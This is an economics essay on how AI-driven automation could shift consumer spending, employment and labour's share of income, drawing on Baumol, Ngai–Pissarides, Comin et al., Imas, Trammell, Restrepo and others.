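Translation fits the pessimistic case better, because lower prices have not brought in enough extra work for translators. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand on online freelance markets fell by 20 to 50 percent for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation. *A technology-oriented mapping of the language and translation industry* (2026) describes flat or falling prices, discounts tied to productivity gains, and declining demand for human translation.

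People may still want a lot of translation. Anyone can now translate an email or a web page without paying a translator, so the amount of translated text can grow enormously without creating work for translators. Figures from freelance platforms probably also exaggerate the loss, since the platforms handle many small, simple jobs. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) describes a splitting market in which machines threaten the cheaper work, while clients at the top still need very good translators and technology-related jobs in the language industry look healthy. Many translators now correct machine output instead, which is often badly paid and which they reportedly dislike.

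Radiologists have done much better so far. Bessen noted in 2015 that computers could already diagnose breast cancer from X-rays at least as well as the average radiologist, but ten years later American hospitals were still short of radiologists. Reading images is only part of the job, and a doctor usually has to sign the report, so the labour needed per scan has probably fallen much less than the software's accuracy would suggest. The shortage is weak evidence that cheaper scans create jobs, because insured patients rarely pay the full price of a scan and an ageing population needs more scans anyway.

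## How spending moves from cheaper goods to other goods

A cheaper product leaves buyers with more money for other things only if they spend less on it in total. In the running example, they spend $10,000 a year before the machine arrives. If the price elasticity is 0.5, they buy 1,291 units at the new price of $6, which costs about $7,750 and leaves about $2,250 for other things. If the elasticity is 1, they still spend $10,000. If it is 1.5, they spend about $12,900, so other industries lose about $2,900 of sales.

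All the workers who make the product keep their jobs only if the elasticity is at least 1.8, but buyers have money left over only if it is below 1. Between those values, the industry needs fewer workers and also takes sales from other industries, so any new jobs have to come from the machine makers' spending.

Economists call long-run shifts of spending and jobs between sectors structural change. They explain it mainly by a price effect and an income effect.

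### The price effect

Suppose people buy a good that automation makes cheaper and a service that it doesn't. Let *σ* now be the elasticity of substitution between these two products, rather than between tasks. If getting richer doesn't change how people divide their budget, then

spending on the good / spending on the service = *k* × (price of the good / price of the service)^(1 − *σ*),

where *k* depends on tastes. Take someone who spends $50 on each, at $1 a unit, and let the price of the good fall to 25 cents.

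| *σ* | Spending on the good | Spending on the service | Units of the good (50 before) | Units of the service (50 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 | $80 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.5 | $33 | $67 | 133 | 67 |
| 1 | $50 | $50 | 200 | 50 |
| 2 | $80 | $20 | 320 | 20 |

With *σ* at 0.5, a price ratio of 1/4 gives a spending ratio of 1/2, so a 50:50 budget moves to about 33:67. The buyer gets far more of the good for a third of her budget and buys a third more of the service. With *σ* at 1, she buys just enough more of the good to offset its lower price, so her spending on the service doesn't change. Above 1, she replaces some of the service with the cheaper good and spends less on the service, much as free machine translation has taken work from human translators.

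Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between goods and services as a whole are below 1. *Structural change and the Kaldor facts in a growth model* (Boppart, 2013) lists values between 0.44 and 0.81. But *Two Types of Tertiarization* (2026), which covers 75 economies, finds values close to 1, which would mean that changes in relative prices have little effect on how spending is divided between the two. Its method can't cleanly separate the effect of prices from the effect of income, so this is only weak evidence against the lower estimates.

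The price effect is also small unless the cost saving is large. The $5.40 machine from earlier lowers the product's price by 6 percent, which changes the spending ratio by only 3 percent when *σ* is 0.5.

### The income effect

Cheaper products also raise real income, and people don't spend the increase evenly across goods. A household might spend $10,000 of its $50,000 income on food and have an income elasticity of demand for food of 0.5. If its real income rises by 10 percent, its food spending rises by 5 percent to $10,500, leaving $44,500 for everything else, up from $40,000. Food's share of the budget falls from 20 to 19.1 percent even if relative prices don't change.

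If automation cut all prices by the same proportion, there would be no price effect, but the income effect would still shift spending towards luxuries. When *σ* is below 1, the price effect shifts spending to whatever automation has left expensive, while the income effect shifts it to whatever richer people want, which machines may make just as easily. In *What will be scarce?* (2026), the economist Alex Imas expects the income effect to shift much of this spending to a "relational sector", where buyers value the human involvement. He cites research by Joachim Hubmer in which richer households spend relatively more on labour-intensive products.

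It also matters who gets richer. If a monopoly supplier keeps the saving, the income effect follows the tastes of its shareholders.

### American farms

According to Imas, about 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900, compared with fewer than 2 percent now. As food got cheaper, people ate more, but not nearly enough to keep the farmhands employed, and workers moved into manufacturing and later into services.

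*Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2020) estimates how food spending changes as American households get richer. For the average household between 1999 and 2010, spending on groceries rose by 0.37 percent for each 1 percent rise in total spending. At that rate, a household that doubled its total spending would spend about 29 percent more on groceries. Groceries made up 12 percent of the budget in the American sample, while food made up 52 percent in a sample of Indian households from 2007 to 2012.

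The share of their budgets that Americans spend on groceries is therefore much larger than the share of Americans who farm. Much of the difference comes from spending on the steps between the farm and the shopper, as with the bag of corn chips. Some of the jobs that replaced farm work were in the same supply chain, closer to the customer.

Income seems to have mattered more than relative prices for most of this history. *Economic Geography and Structural Change* (2024) cites a study in which Benjamin Dennis and Talan Iscan attribute most of the American move out of farming between 1800 and 1950 to income effects.

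### Baumol's cost disease

In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, Baumol (1967) explained why services that machines can't improve keep getting more expensive. People who buy an air conditioner don't know or care how much labour went into it, so manufacturers can keep reducing that labour. But a half-hour horn quintet takes five players half an hour each, and critics and audiences would not welcome fewer players. Baumol grouped teaching with live music because parents judge a school partly by how small its classes are.

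Air conditioner factories and musical quintets hire from the same labour market, so in the long run their wages rise together. Suppose that wages and factory productivity both grow by 2 percent a year. Each hour of factory labour costs more, but each air conditioner takes less labour to make, so its labour cost doesn't change. A quintet's performance takes as much labour as before, so its cost rises by 2 percent a year and doubles in 35 years.

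Wages cancel out of the ratio between the two costs, so the relative price changes in the same way whatever happens to wages. If automation kept wages flat for 35 years, the quintet would cost the same as before and the air conditioner would cost half as much. A rise in the price of services relative to goods therefore doesn't show that service workers are doing well.

Baumol then asked what happens to jobs. If people keep spending the same proportions of their money on goods and services, the division of labour between the two sectors doesn't change, and they buy fewer and fewer services relative to goods. If they instead keep buying goods and services in the same proportions, workers have to move:

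| Years | Workers in services | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.0% a year |
| 35 | 67% | 0.7% a year |
| 70 | 80% | 0.4% a year |

(Factory productivity grows by 2 percent a year and service productivity doesn't grow.)

Growth slows because fewer and fewer people work in the sector where productivity is rising. But people still have a third more of both goods and services after 35 years, and 60 percent more after 70, even as services take up a growing share of spending.

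Some services shrink or disappear as their prices rise. Baumol expected people to keep paying for education and retailing, while fine restaurants, handmade furniture and made-to-measure clothes would become luxuries or disappear. He thought amateurs would take over some of the rest, including much of theatre and music. Large country houses had already become too expensive to run, even for many of the wealthy. Nordhaus, in *Baumol's Diseases*, found the same pattern in American industries between 1948 and 2001. In industries with slow productivity growth, prices rose and output fell relative to other industries.

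Baumol also believed that technology largely determines which activities are stagnant, and this is the riskiest part of his argument to apply to AI. He counted retailing among the stagnant activities, yet Jones and Tonetti estimate that automation of new tasks accounts for half of retail productivity growth since 1987. A service may therefore be scarce today only because the technology to automate it does not yet exist.

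### Where the workers go

Baumol's model had two sectors and no capital. Ngai and Pissarides (2007), in *Structural Change in a Multi-Sector Model of Growth*, extended it to any number of sectors, all of which use both capital and labour. The sectors are identical except that productivity grows faster in some than in others, and every product has an income elasticity of 1, so only the price effect operates. For any two sectors that make only consumer goods,

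growth in relative employment = (1 − *σ*) × gap in productivity growth.

If *σ* is below 1, workers move to the sector with slower productivity growth. For example, if *σ* is 0.5 and productivity grows by 3 percent a year in one sector and 1 percent in the other, employment in the slower sector grows by 1 percent a year relative to the faster one. At that rate, the ratio of employment in the slower sector to employment in the faster one doubles in about 70 years. If AI widened the gap in productivity growth to 10 percentage points, the ratio would double in about 14 years. If *σ* is above 1, workers move towards the automated sector, where productivity grows faster.

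In the long run, all the workers who make consumer goods end up in the sector with the slowest productivity growth. Workers who make capital goods and materials don't move there, because every sector still needs equipment and supplies.

In this model, total output grows at a constant rate when measured in manufactured goods. Much of the apparent conflict with Baumol's slowdown comes from that choice of unit. Measured by what consumers can buy, growth still slows as workers move between sectors, though not to zero, because even the slowest sector benefits from cheaper equipment. Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2022), in *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease*, conclude that this process contributed importantly to America's post-war productivity slowdown.

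Ngai and Pissarides assume that everyone has a job and can change sectors instantly. Their model therefore predicts which sectors will hire, but it can't show whether there will be enough jobs or how long people will spend looking for them.

### How much each effect explains

Prices alone can't explain how American spending has shifted since the Second World War. According to Boppart, the price of goods fell by about 1.6 percent a year relative to services, and goods' share of consumer spending fell by about 1 percent a year. Even if *σ* were zero, the price effect could make spending on services grow at most 1.6 percent a year faster than spending on goods. But when goods took half the budget, spending on services was growing about 2 percent a year faster. People were buying more services relative to goods even though services were becoming more expensive by comparison.

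Boppart separated the income effect from the price effect by comparing households. Rich and poor households face roughly the same prices in any given year, so if rich households spend a smaller share on goods, the difference reflects income. In the published version of his paper (2014), he estimates that the two effects are about equally important.

Comin and colleagues give the income effect much more weight. They used data on employment, prices and consumption in 39 countries since the late 1940s, from Ghana to the United States, and divided each economy into agriculture, manufacturing and services. They gave each sector its own sensitivity to income, which can persist however rich people become. In many earlier models, the income effect fades as a country grows because it depends on people needing some minimum amount of food, which is a trivial part of spending in a rich country. Comin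 and colleagues then estimated how each country's employment moved with relative prices and real consumption.

| Share of the predicted change within countries | Agriculture relative to manufacturing | Services relative to manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Price effect alone | 2% | 27% |
| Income effect alone | 98% | 84% |

The second column adds up to more than 100 percent because prices and incomes changed together. Comin and colleagues credit the whole overlap to prices, which leaves at least 73 percent for income. (Imas gives the figure as over 75 percent.)

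This is a percentage of only the change that the model predicts, though, and the model accounts for only 29 percent of the actual movement in employment shares within countries. That is still about twice as much as either of the two rival models it was tested against, one of which is based on Boppart's.

The estimates differ partly because Boppart studied one country and combined farm products with manufactures, so his estimates leave out the move from farms to factories, where income effects are strongest. But when Comin and colleagues did the same, they still attributed only 26 percent of the change to prices. The choice of demand formula matters too. In Boppart's formula, people respond less and less to relative prices as the economy grows. Comin and colleagues generated artificial data from their own model and analysed it with both formulas. With Boppart's formula, they attributed four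 times as much of the change to prices as with their own. This test can't show which formula is right, because the model that generated the data assumes theirs.

The estimated price effect might also be larger with better price statistics. In the richer countries of the OECD, price effects alone explain 13 and 36 percent of the two shifts, compared with 2 and 27 percent in the whole sample, and Comin and colleagues suggest that better measurement may be part of the reason.

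Another reason is that economists disagree about what counts as a service. In *Two Perspectives on Preferences and Structural Transformation*, Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2013) illustrate this with a cotton shirt. One method counts the whole price of the shirt as spending on manufactures. The other divides it between the farm that grew the cotton, the factory that made the shirt and the shop that sold it. Using American data from 1947 to 2010, they find that income effects dominate with the first method and that price effects matter much more with the second.

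The second method gives prices more weight because a shirt needs cotton, sewing and selling in fairly fixed proportions. If sewing gets cheaper, the shop's share of the shirt's price rises even though buyers' preferences haven't changed. This method seems more relevant to jobs because it traces spending to the people who do the work. However, Comin and colleagues repeated their analysis with it and found similar results, so the choice of method doesn't explain the whole disagreement.

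Both effects are probably large, but these estimates are a poor guide to what AI will do. They mostly describe shifts from farming to manufacturing and from manufacturing to services, which rich countries have largely completed. Comin and colleagues put the income elasticity of services at 1.29 in Tanzania but only 1.04 in the Netherlands, because the Dutch already spend most of their money on services. AI is automating services such as programming and translation, so much of the next shift will be from some services to others, and an average for all services can't show which ones will gain.

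### Why capital's share of income can stay stable

The price effect also affects how income divides between workers and the owners of machines. In the Jones and Liu model described earlier, better machines can offset the effect of further automation on labour's share. Aghion, Jones and Jones show in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that a growing stock of machines can do the same, so that capital's share levels off at about a third even as machines take over nearly all tasks.

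Let *I* again be the share of tasks that machines do, and let *K*/*L* be the amount of capital per worker, in units such that one unit of capital does as much of a task as one worker. If *σ* is 0.5, then

capital's income / labour's income = (*I* / (1 − *I*))² / (*K*/*L*).

Automating more tasks raises *I* and capital's share of income, but building more machines lowers capital's share because automated products become cheaper and take up less of people's spending.

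Keeping capital's share of income stable in this way takes a very large increase in capital. If machines do half of all tasks and there are two units of capital per worker, capital gets a third of income. For that share to stay at a third when machines do three-quarters of tasks, capital per worker has to rise ninefold. If it only triples, capital's share rises to 60 percent.

Aghion, Jones and Jones simulate an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Capital's share of income rises from zero towards about one-third, so workers still earn about two-thirds even as they do fewer and fewer tasks. People pay a lot for the remaining human tasks because everything else depends on them.

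But the labour share stays stable in this model because of the rate of automation they chose. They write that automation could raise capital's share faster or slower than cheaper products lower it, and that economists don't know enough to say which. The result also requires *σ* to be below 1, as in the Jones and Liu model. So the model shows that a stable labour share is possible under extensive automation, but it doesn't show that this is likely.

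### The cost of scarce services

A worker whose wage keeps up with other people's can still afford services that become relatively more expensive. A mother who earns the same wage as her child's piano teacher pays an hour's wages for an hour's lesson, however much wages rise, and she also gains from cheaper goods. But if her pay stays the same while the teacher's doubles, she has to work two hours for the same lesson. Displaced workers who take lower-paid jobs may therefore be unable to afford childcare or nursing homes, even as televisions get cheaper. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* discusses this problem for poorer households when income inequality is growing.

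Governments pay for many of these services so that people don't have to buy them out of their own wages. Baumol expected city budgets to keep rising because most of the money went on schools, police, hospitals and other services with little scope for productivity growth. He thought mayors were not to blame for the rise and that nothing could stop it.

Automation may strain public budgets more by shifting taxable income from workers to owners. If a government taxes wages at 40 percent and profits at 20 percent, it loses $20 in revenue for every $100 of income that shifts. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models this effect for the 27 European Union countries, most of which tax labour more heavily than capital. In its main scenario, machines take over another 5 percent of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 percent in public services, and each newly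 automated task initially costs 20 percent less.

| | Governments expand services with demand | Governments keep services fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of output | 12% | 14% |
| Change in the budget deficit, as a share of output | up by nearly 1 point | down by 1.5 points |

(Tax rates stay the same, and the deficit leaves out interest on public debt.)

When public services expand with demand, the deficit grows even though the economy is 12 percent larger. Almost all of the increase in the deficit comes from the shift of income towards capital, while the rising relative cost of public services adds less than 0.1 points. That contribution is probably small because the scenario involves modest cost savings on few tasks, which don't raise wages enough to make nurses and teachers much more expensive. Baumol's effect could be stronger if the savings were larger, or if voters wanted health care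 and education to grow faster than their incomes.

In the main scenario, public services can grow by 7.3 percent without increasing the deficit, but people would want them to grow by 11.3 percent. Governments could also cover the difference by slowing the growth of cash benefits. Bastani and colleagues assume that benefits grow as fast as the economy. If governments tied them to prices or wages instead, the saving would more than offset the extra deficit, but pensioners and unemployed people would receive a smaller share of the gains from automation.

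The model assumes that everyone who wants a job has one, so it leaves out the cost of supporting displaced workers. It also assumes that firms can get as much capital as they want at an unchanged cost. If the amount of capital is fixed, the deficit changes by less, but wages fall. If foreign investors supply all the additional capital, the deficit rises even when governments keep services fixed, because part of the income from automation leaves the country before anyone can tax it or spend it there.

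## Which goods stay scarce, and whether they need workers

When automation saves people money and they spend it on goods that are still scarce, their spending creates jobs only if producing those goods takes workers. Spending on evening classes helps to pay teachers, for example, but bidding for existing flats only raises rents.

Even spending on labour doesn't always create jobs. If everyone wants to hear the same violinist, the extra money raises her fee because she can't play many more concerts. Teaching and nursing can take on new people when demand grows.

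It also matters why a good needs workers. Barbers have jobs because no machine cuts hair well, so a good enough machine could replace them. Computers play chess far better than any person, yet people still spend more on watching humans play than on watching computers play. The economist Philip Trammell calls a good human-intrinsic if buyers value it partly because a person provides it. If machines keep improving, workers will increasingly depend on what people spend on such goods.

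### The relational sector

Alex Imas, who works at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, thinks people will spend a lot on what he calls the relational sector, which includes teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers and hotel staff, as well as artists and craftspeople. His opening example is Starbucks. Making coffee is easy to mechanise, and the company spent years adding machines and cutting staff. It then decided this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop.

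One company's change of plan could have many causes, so Imas relies more on experiments about why people want things. He and Kristof Madarasz found that people would pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that some of the group, chosen at random, would not be allowed to get it. The participants were anonymous, so they couldn't be showing off, and because the exclusion was random, it wasn't evidence of the product's quality. They seemed to value having something that others couldn't. Imas argues that this desire is hard to satisfy because people judge what they have against what others have, so spending on it should keep growing as people get richer.

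In another experiment, which Imas ran with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. A print made by a person was worth 44 percent more if it was the only copy rather than one of many, but a print made by AI was worth only 21 percent more. Imas concludes that people see anything AI makes as reproducible, however few copies exist. In June 2026, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, he said it made "no difference" to the value of an AI print how many copies existed. That doesn't match the 21 percent increase reported in the essay, which is the more precise account.

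Other researchers have also found a preference for human work. In *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* (2023), people valued AI-labelled art less than art labelled as human-made, even when the AI had only assisted a human artist. East Carolina University's *Research reveals consumers value human-created art over AI art* (2026) describes another study of the same question.

These experiments are decent evidence that people will pay for something because a human made it, but they provide little evidence about jobs. An artist spends the same time making a print whether she sells one copy or 500, so exclusivity raises the price without adding any hours of work. Part of the value also comes from other people not having the print, so it can't be extended to everyone. The results may well not apply to nursing, where patients may care more about getting well than about who treats them. Imas himself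 told Patel that economists lack the data they need. They would need to measure how much more people will pay for a service if a person still does a particular part of it.

Imas also cites what richer people buy as evidence. In a 2022 American survey, the richest fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, and the gap was much larger for dining out, entertainment and education. He says the more relational sectors employ nearly 50 million Americans. That figure presumably includes many workers whom customers never meet, such as hospital billing clerks.

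The jobs may also suit some workers better than others. *The Income Channel to Labor-Market Polarization* finds that the sectors that grow as people get richer mostly employ high-skilled and low-skilled workers. Middle-skilled workers, such as office workers, would therefore gain less. The paper estimates that this effect explains 42 percent of the rise in high-skilled workers' relative wages between 1980 and 2016, and 210 percent of the rise for low-skilled workers. The second figure is above 100 percent, so other forces must have pushed low-skilled workers' relative wages down.

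Imas accepts that labour's share of income may fall, but argues that it will stay substantial because spending will move towards human work. He limits the argument to rich countries. Countries that make standard goods for export could lose those industries and have too few rich customers at home to support new ones.

### How workers could get nearly all the income

Trammell, who works at Epoch AI and Stanford, had already examined the optimistic case in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for the research group Forethought. He begins with an example in which even a mild taste for human work eventually gives workers nearly all income. Let *K* be the amount of machine-made goods per person and *L* the amount of human work per person. A buyer's satisfaction is

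10(1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*)).

Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human work at most 1, so people could live very well without any human work. But each additional machine-made good adds less satisfaction than the one before, and the number of machines can grow while the number of workers per person can't. Relative prices depend on how much satisfaction one more unit of each would add. With *L* fixed at 1, the relative prices are as follows.

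| Machine-made goods per person | Price of human work ÷ price of a machine-made good | Workers' share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 12% |
| 5 | 5.5 | 52% |
| 10 | 810 | 99% |

Someone with ten machine-made goods has almost no use for an eleventh, so people spend nearly all their money on each other's work. The same happens whenever there is a limit to how much satisfaction people can get from machine-made goods.

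Human work is also a luxury in this example. At the prices in the third row, a person with less than about 38 percent of the average budget buys none of it, while an extremely rich person spends about five-sixths of her budget on it.

Trammell thinks standard growth models understate this possibility. In these models, output is usually a single good that people can either consume or turn into new machines, so a shortage of workers limits both consumption and the supply of machines. But if robots can build robots, the stock of machines can grow very fast while concerts stay just as scarce.

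### Time and new inventions

Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share of income to fall towards zero in the long run. He thinks the taste for human work will slow the fall but not reverse it.

Part of his reason is that many other things will stay scarce too, including minerals, natural beaches, antiques and clear flight paths for private jets. People could spend their money on any of these just as they could on human work. Mining currently makes up 1.2 percent of American GDP. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 percent, and wages in that sector come to less than 0.6 percent of GDP.

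Some people may also keep wanting more of what machines can provide. They might want to live much longer, or to create as many happy artificial minds as possible. If these people were wealthy enough, their spending could keep machines valuable after everyone else had stopped wanting more.

Another problem is that enjoying human work takes time. To show this, Trammell changes the formula so that *L* is the fraction of her time that a person spends on human-intrinsic goods, and the rest goes on machine-made ones:

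(1 − *L*) × *N*(1 − e^(−*K*)) + *L*.

Here *N* is the quality of machine-made goods. Spending all her time on human-intrinsic goods is worth 1, and spending it all on machine-made goods is worth *N*(1 − e^(−*K*)). Once the value of machine-made goods exceeds 1, she spends no time on human-intrinsic goods, even if they are free. Trammell compares this to taxis. Many people prefer a driverless Waymo to an Uber, and a rich person who does would not switch even if the Uber were free. Appetite is limited in the same way as time, because someone who eats a meal cooked by a person has less room for one that a machine might cook better.

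The formula assumes that the first hour with a person is worth no more than the tenth. If people value a little human company very highly, they will keep some time for it however good machines get. So limited time probably restricts the human work people buy but doesn't eliminate it.

Trammell's strongest argument is that new products can keep an existing good from becoming relatively valuable. Original Coca-Cola made up more than half of American soda sales in 1940 and makes up less than a fifth now. If 7Up had been its only competitor, people would eventually have had all the 7Up they wanted, and Coke would have become relatively valuable. But other companies kept inventing new drinks, which prevented this.

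He gives a similar example from Mongolia in the year 1000. An economist there might have predicted that horses, cheese and yurts would become plentiful, and that people would eventually spend nearly all their money on songs, which would take as much labour as ever. Today people still spend almost nothing on singers, largely because of inventions such as cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace.

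Inventions keep raising the 10 in the first formula, which is the most satisfaction that machine-made goods can provide. Suppose this ceiling grows as fast as the quantity of those goods, so that one more of them is always worth as much as one more unit of human work. Workers' share of spending is then 50 percent with one machine-made good per person, 9 percent with ten and 1 percent with a hundred. If AI can both invent and make products, the ceiling could rise faster than it ever has.

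The Coke comparison is limited because people have only ever compared one soda with another. Trammell concedes that labour has been the major exception to his rule, since nobody has found a good substitute for nurses or teachers. He attributes this to abilities that machines lacked, and doubts that human identity alone would protect workers equally well. But he grants that it might, and that perhaps no machine-made entertainment will ever beat watching Messi.

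### Richer buyers and a falling labour share

Hubmer (2023), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, measured how much labour goes into what American households buy. He traced each product through its whole supply chain, so the labour in a car includes the work of steelmakers and accountants. In his 2018 draft, the share of spending that pays for labour was 6 to 8 percentage points higher for households at the 90th percentile of income than for those at the 10th.

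Economic growth should therefore have raised labour's share of income, but the share fell by 5.3 percentage points between 1982 and 2007. Hubmer attributes the fall to cheaper equipment, which led firms to replace workers. Until about 1980, richer buyers' taste for labour-intensive products offset this effect. The price of equipment relative to consumer goods then began to fall by roughly 6 percent a year instead of 3, and that taste was no longer enough to offset the replacement of workers.

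Hubmer's explanation requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1, while most earlier studies put it well below 1. One reason may be that he counts substitution along the whole supply chain, including outsourcing to firms that use fewer workers. He infers the elasticity from how labour's share fell most for products that take a lot of equipment to make. Rising markups could have produced the same pattern, but controlling for them hardly changed his estimate. However, a version of the model that matches actual investment predicts that labour's share falls by only 3.7 percentage points.

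Hubmer's figures also suggest that the income effect is modest. If every household spent like one at the 90th percentile, labour income would rise by a few cents per dollar of spending. And the value of a labour-intensive product doesn't necessarily depend on people doing the work. A university employs many people today, but students may not mind if software takes over admissions or marking.

### Singers or doctors?

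In a debate with Imas about this history, in the comments on Imas's essay, Trammell objected to treating today's rich as a guide to the future. He argued that rich people have probably bought more handmade things than poor people since the Dark Ages. Yet societies that are now hundreds of times richer still spend almost nothing on human performers. In his view, billionaires buy human services today only because nobody has yet invented products they would prefer.

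Imas replied that today's rich, unlike medieval lords, can choose cheap mass-produced goods over handmade ones, yet they still spend heavily on human services. He expected many new products to involve people as well. He also rejected singers as a test and used doctors instead on Patel's podcast. Doctors spend much of their time on insurance forms and calls to drug companies. Machines could take over everything except telling patients their diagnosis and supporting them, and patients might pay extra for a person to do that.

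Trammell granted that if medicine and coffee shops count as partly relational, spending on relational goods may have risen a lot and could keep rising. Much of the disagreement between Trammell and Imas is therefore about which goods to count as relational. Imas's broader category is more realistic but harder to test, because nobody knows how much of a nurse's pay is for her company and how much is for skills that machines don't yet have. Counting more goods as relational also doesn't guarantee many jobs. If talking to patients is a tenth of a doctor's work and machines do the rest, people would have to want ten times as much conversation to keep every doctor employed.

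Demand for workers also depends on who owns the machines. Patel pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors but keeps most of his wealth in Meta, which spends money on data centres. Trammell argued that people who never tire of owning more capital will save the most and could eventually hold most of the wealth, so that the economy mostly produces what they want. Imas replied that tycoons have usually wanted admiration and ended up spending their money on things such as libraries, but he had no answer to the possibility that a few exceptions could still accumulate most of the wealth. Trammell thought such people had not taken over the economy because they left their money to children who squandered it or to foundations that spent it. That could change if people lived much longer.

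### Land and housing

Land is a scarce good that needs no workers to produce it, and Ricardo's *Principles* explains who profits from it. He imagines three grades of land, on which the same labour and capital produce 100, 90 and 80 quarters of corn. While there is plenty of the best land, nobody pays rent for it. Once a growing population needs all three grades, a farmer does equally well paying 20 quarters for the best land, 10 for the middling land or nothing for the worst. The landlords then receive 30 quarters in total without doing any more work.

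Automation can also lower rents. If a machine increases harvests and people eat no more than before, farmers can abandon the worst land, and rents fall. Ricardo expected rents to stay lower until the population grew. Trammell also cites farming as a case where people found ways to use less of a scarce resource.

The American writer Henry George disagreed in *Progress and Poverty* (1879). He argued that people always want more, so they use whatever labour they save to make other things, which also require land. Labour-saving inventions would therefore raise rents even if the population stayed the same. He proposed replacing other taxes with a tax on the value of land, which would not reduce the supply of land because people cannot produce it.

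Ricardo's argument fits farmland in rich countries better, and George's fits cities, where people bid to live near jobs and each other. Matthew Rognlie found in 2015 that housing accounts for all of the long-run rise in capital's share of net income in rich countries since 1948. If a city allows more building, some of the money people spend on housing goes to construction workers instead of landowners. Workers who own their homes also receive part of any rise in land values, but younger workers who rent do not.

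In Patel's podcast, Imas doubted that a land tax like George's would raise enough to share out the gains from AI. A house is valuable largely because it is close to other people, and Patel thought that closeness would matter little in an economy of machines. That seems right for the land under most houses. But machines will need land for mines and power generation, and the owners of that land could do very well.

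### Energy and contests

The supply of energy is less fixed than the supply of land, because people can build more power stations. Building them employs many workers for a few years, but running them takes far fewer. If the limit is fuel rather than power stations, the extra money goes to the fuel's owners, much as it goes to landlords in Ricardo's theory.

Spending on a good doesn't necessarily fall when its supply grows. Oil was once used only in lamps, but as production grew about a thousandfold, people began to burn it in cars and jets and turn it into plastic, and its share of GDP rose. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, warn that materials, space and energy could limit growth even if machines did all the work. If so, these resources would become more valuable, and hardly any of the income from them would go to wages.

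Trammell also describes what he calls contest goods, where people care about having more than their rivals. Suppose two companies in a lawsuit each spend $1 million on AI lawyers, and the price of AI legal work halves. Each might buy twice as much to keep up with the other. They would then still spend $2 million in total, and neither would be more likely to win.

How spending changes as prices keep falling depends on the kind of contest. In a lawsuit, extra effort may eventually stop helping because the evidence decides the case, so the share of income spent on lawyers falls. In a war, the side with slightly more weapons might be almost certain to win, so military spending could take a growing share of income indefinitely. Marketing and cybersecurity are also contests. All four fields now employ many people, but few customers care whether a person or a machine finds the security flaws in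 their network.

### Computing power

AI itself runs on a scarce resource. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers could do any kind of work, given enough computing power. He includes work such as therapy, on the assumption that enough computing power could make up for the missing human touch. (Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.)

People keep working in this economy because computing power is limited. A worker who does a job saves the computing power that would otherwise go on it, and the value of that computing power sets the wage. In the simplest version, total output is

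*A* × (computing power + the computing power needed to replace all workers),

where *A* is the output from one unit of computing power. Take 100 workers, each of whom could be replaced by one unit that produces $50,000 a year.

| Units of computing power | Total output | Pay per worker | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10 million | $50,000 | 50% |
| 900 | $50 million | $50,000 | 10% |
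| 9,900 | $500 million | $50,000 | 1% |

Workers earn the same in every row, but their share of income shrinks towards zero. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, which the economy can grow without, such as hospitality and crafts. In his account, machines eventually do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work to themselves. But workers' pay can never exceed the cost of the computing power needed to replace them, so it stops growing with the economy.

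That stage could be a long way off. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers together could perform about 10^21, the equivalent of 1,000 to 100,000 brains. To match eight billion people, computing power would have to grow 80,000-fold to 8 million-fold, which would take 16 to 23 years if it doubled every year. But operations per second are a crude measure of work, and a computer may need far fewer operations than a brain to do a particular job.

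In Restrepo's model, pay during the transition also depends on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, total wages rise, although workers in a particular occupation lose some pay while machines take over one of their tasks. If the limit is AI's capabilities, pay in an occupation can drop suddenly when AI becomes able to do the occupation's last remaining task.

Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, asks what happens if there is more computing power than useful work for it. Suppose AI solves 80 percent of the problems it attempts, and each solved problem is worth $1.

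- If there are more problems than computing power, each attempt by AI earns 80 cents for the owner of the computers. People have work because they save computing power or solve what AI can't.
- If there is more computing power than problems and AI can work alone, computing power becomes free. The 80 cents goes to whoever controls the problems, such as a firm with customers, and anyone who knows less than the AI is out of work.
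- If every problem still needs a person, for example to take legal responsibility, all the income goes to workers. Their pay becomes more equal because expertise adds less when everyone has an excellent free assistant.

Firms can also create new problems for AI to solve by working out what customers need, finding the data and arranging for someone to check the results. If this costs 30 cents per problem, firms keep doing it until computing power is scarce again and earns 50 cents. If it costs more than 80 cents, they stop, and people who know less than the AI stay out of work.

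Cheap computing power lowers the price of everything AI makes, but it also lowers the most an employer will pay a person for work AI can do. This complicates Benjamin Jones's hope for machines vastly cheaper than workers.

### When machines can do everything

According to Trammell, nothing is fully automated yet. In the American computer and electronics industry, for example, about half of the price still goes to labour along the supply chain. The real change would come when machines can make both a product and the machines that produce it, with no human work at any stage.

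*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes the limit with the formula

*Y* = *A* × *F*(*K*, *L* + *M*),

where *Y* is output, *A* the level of technology, *K* ordinary capital, *L* human workers and *M* the number of workers that AI and robots could replace. Machines and people do the same work, so they share the income from it. Suppose that two-thirds of all income goes to this work, whoever does it. If machines do nine times as much of it as people, people receive a tenth of the two-thirds, or less than 7 percent of all income.

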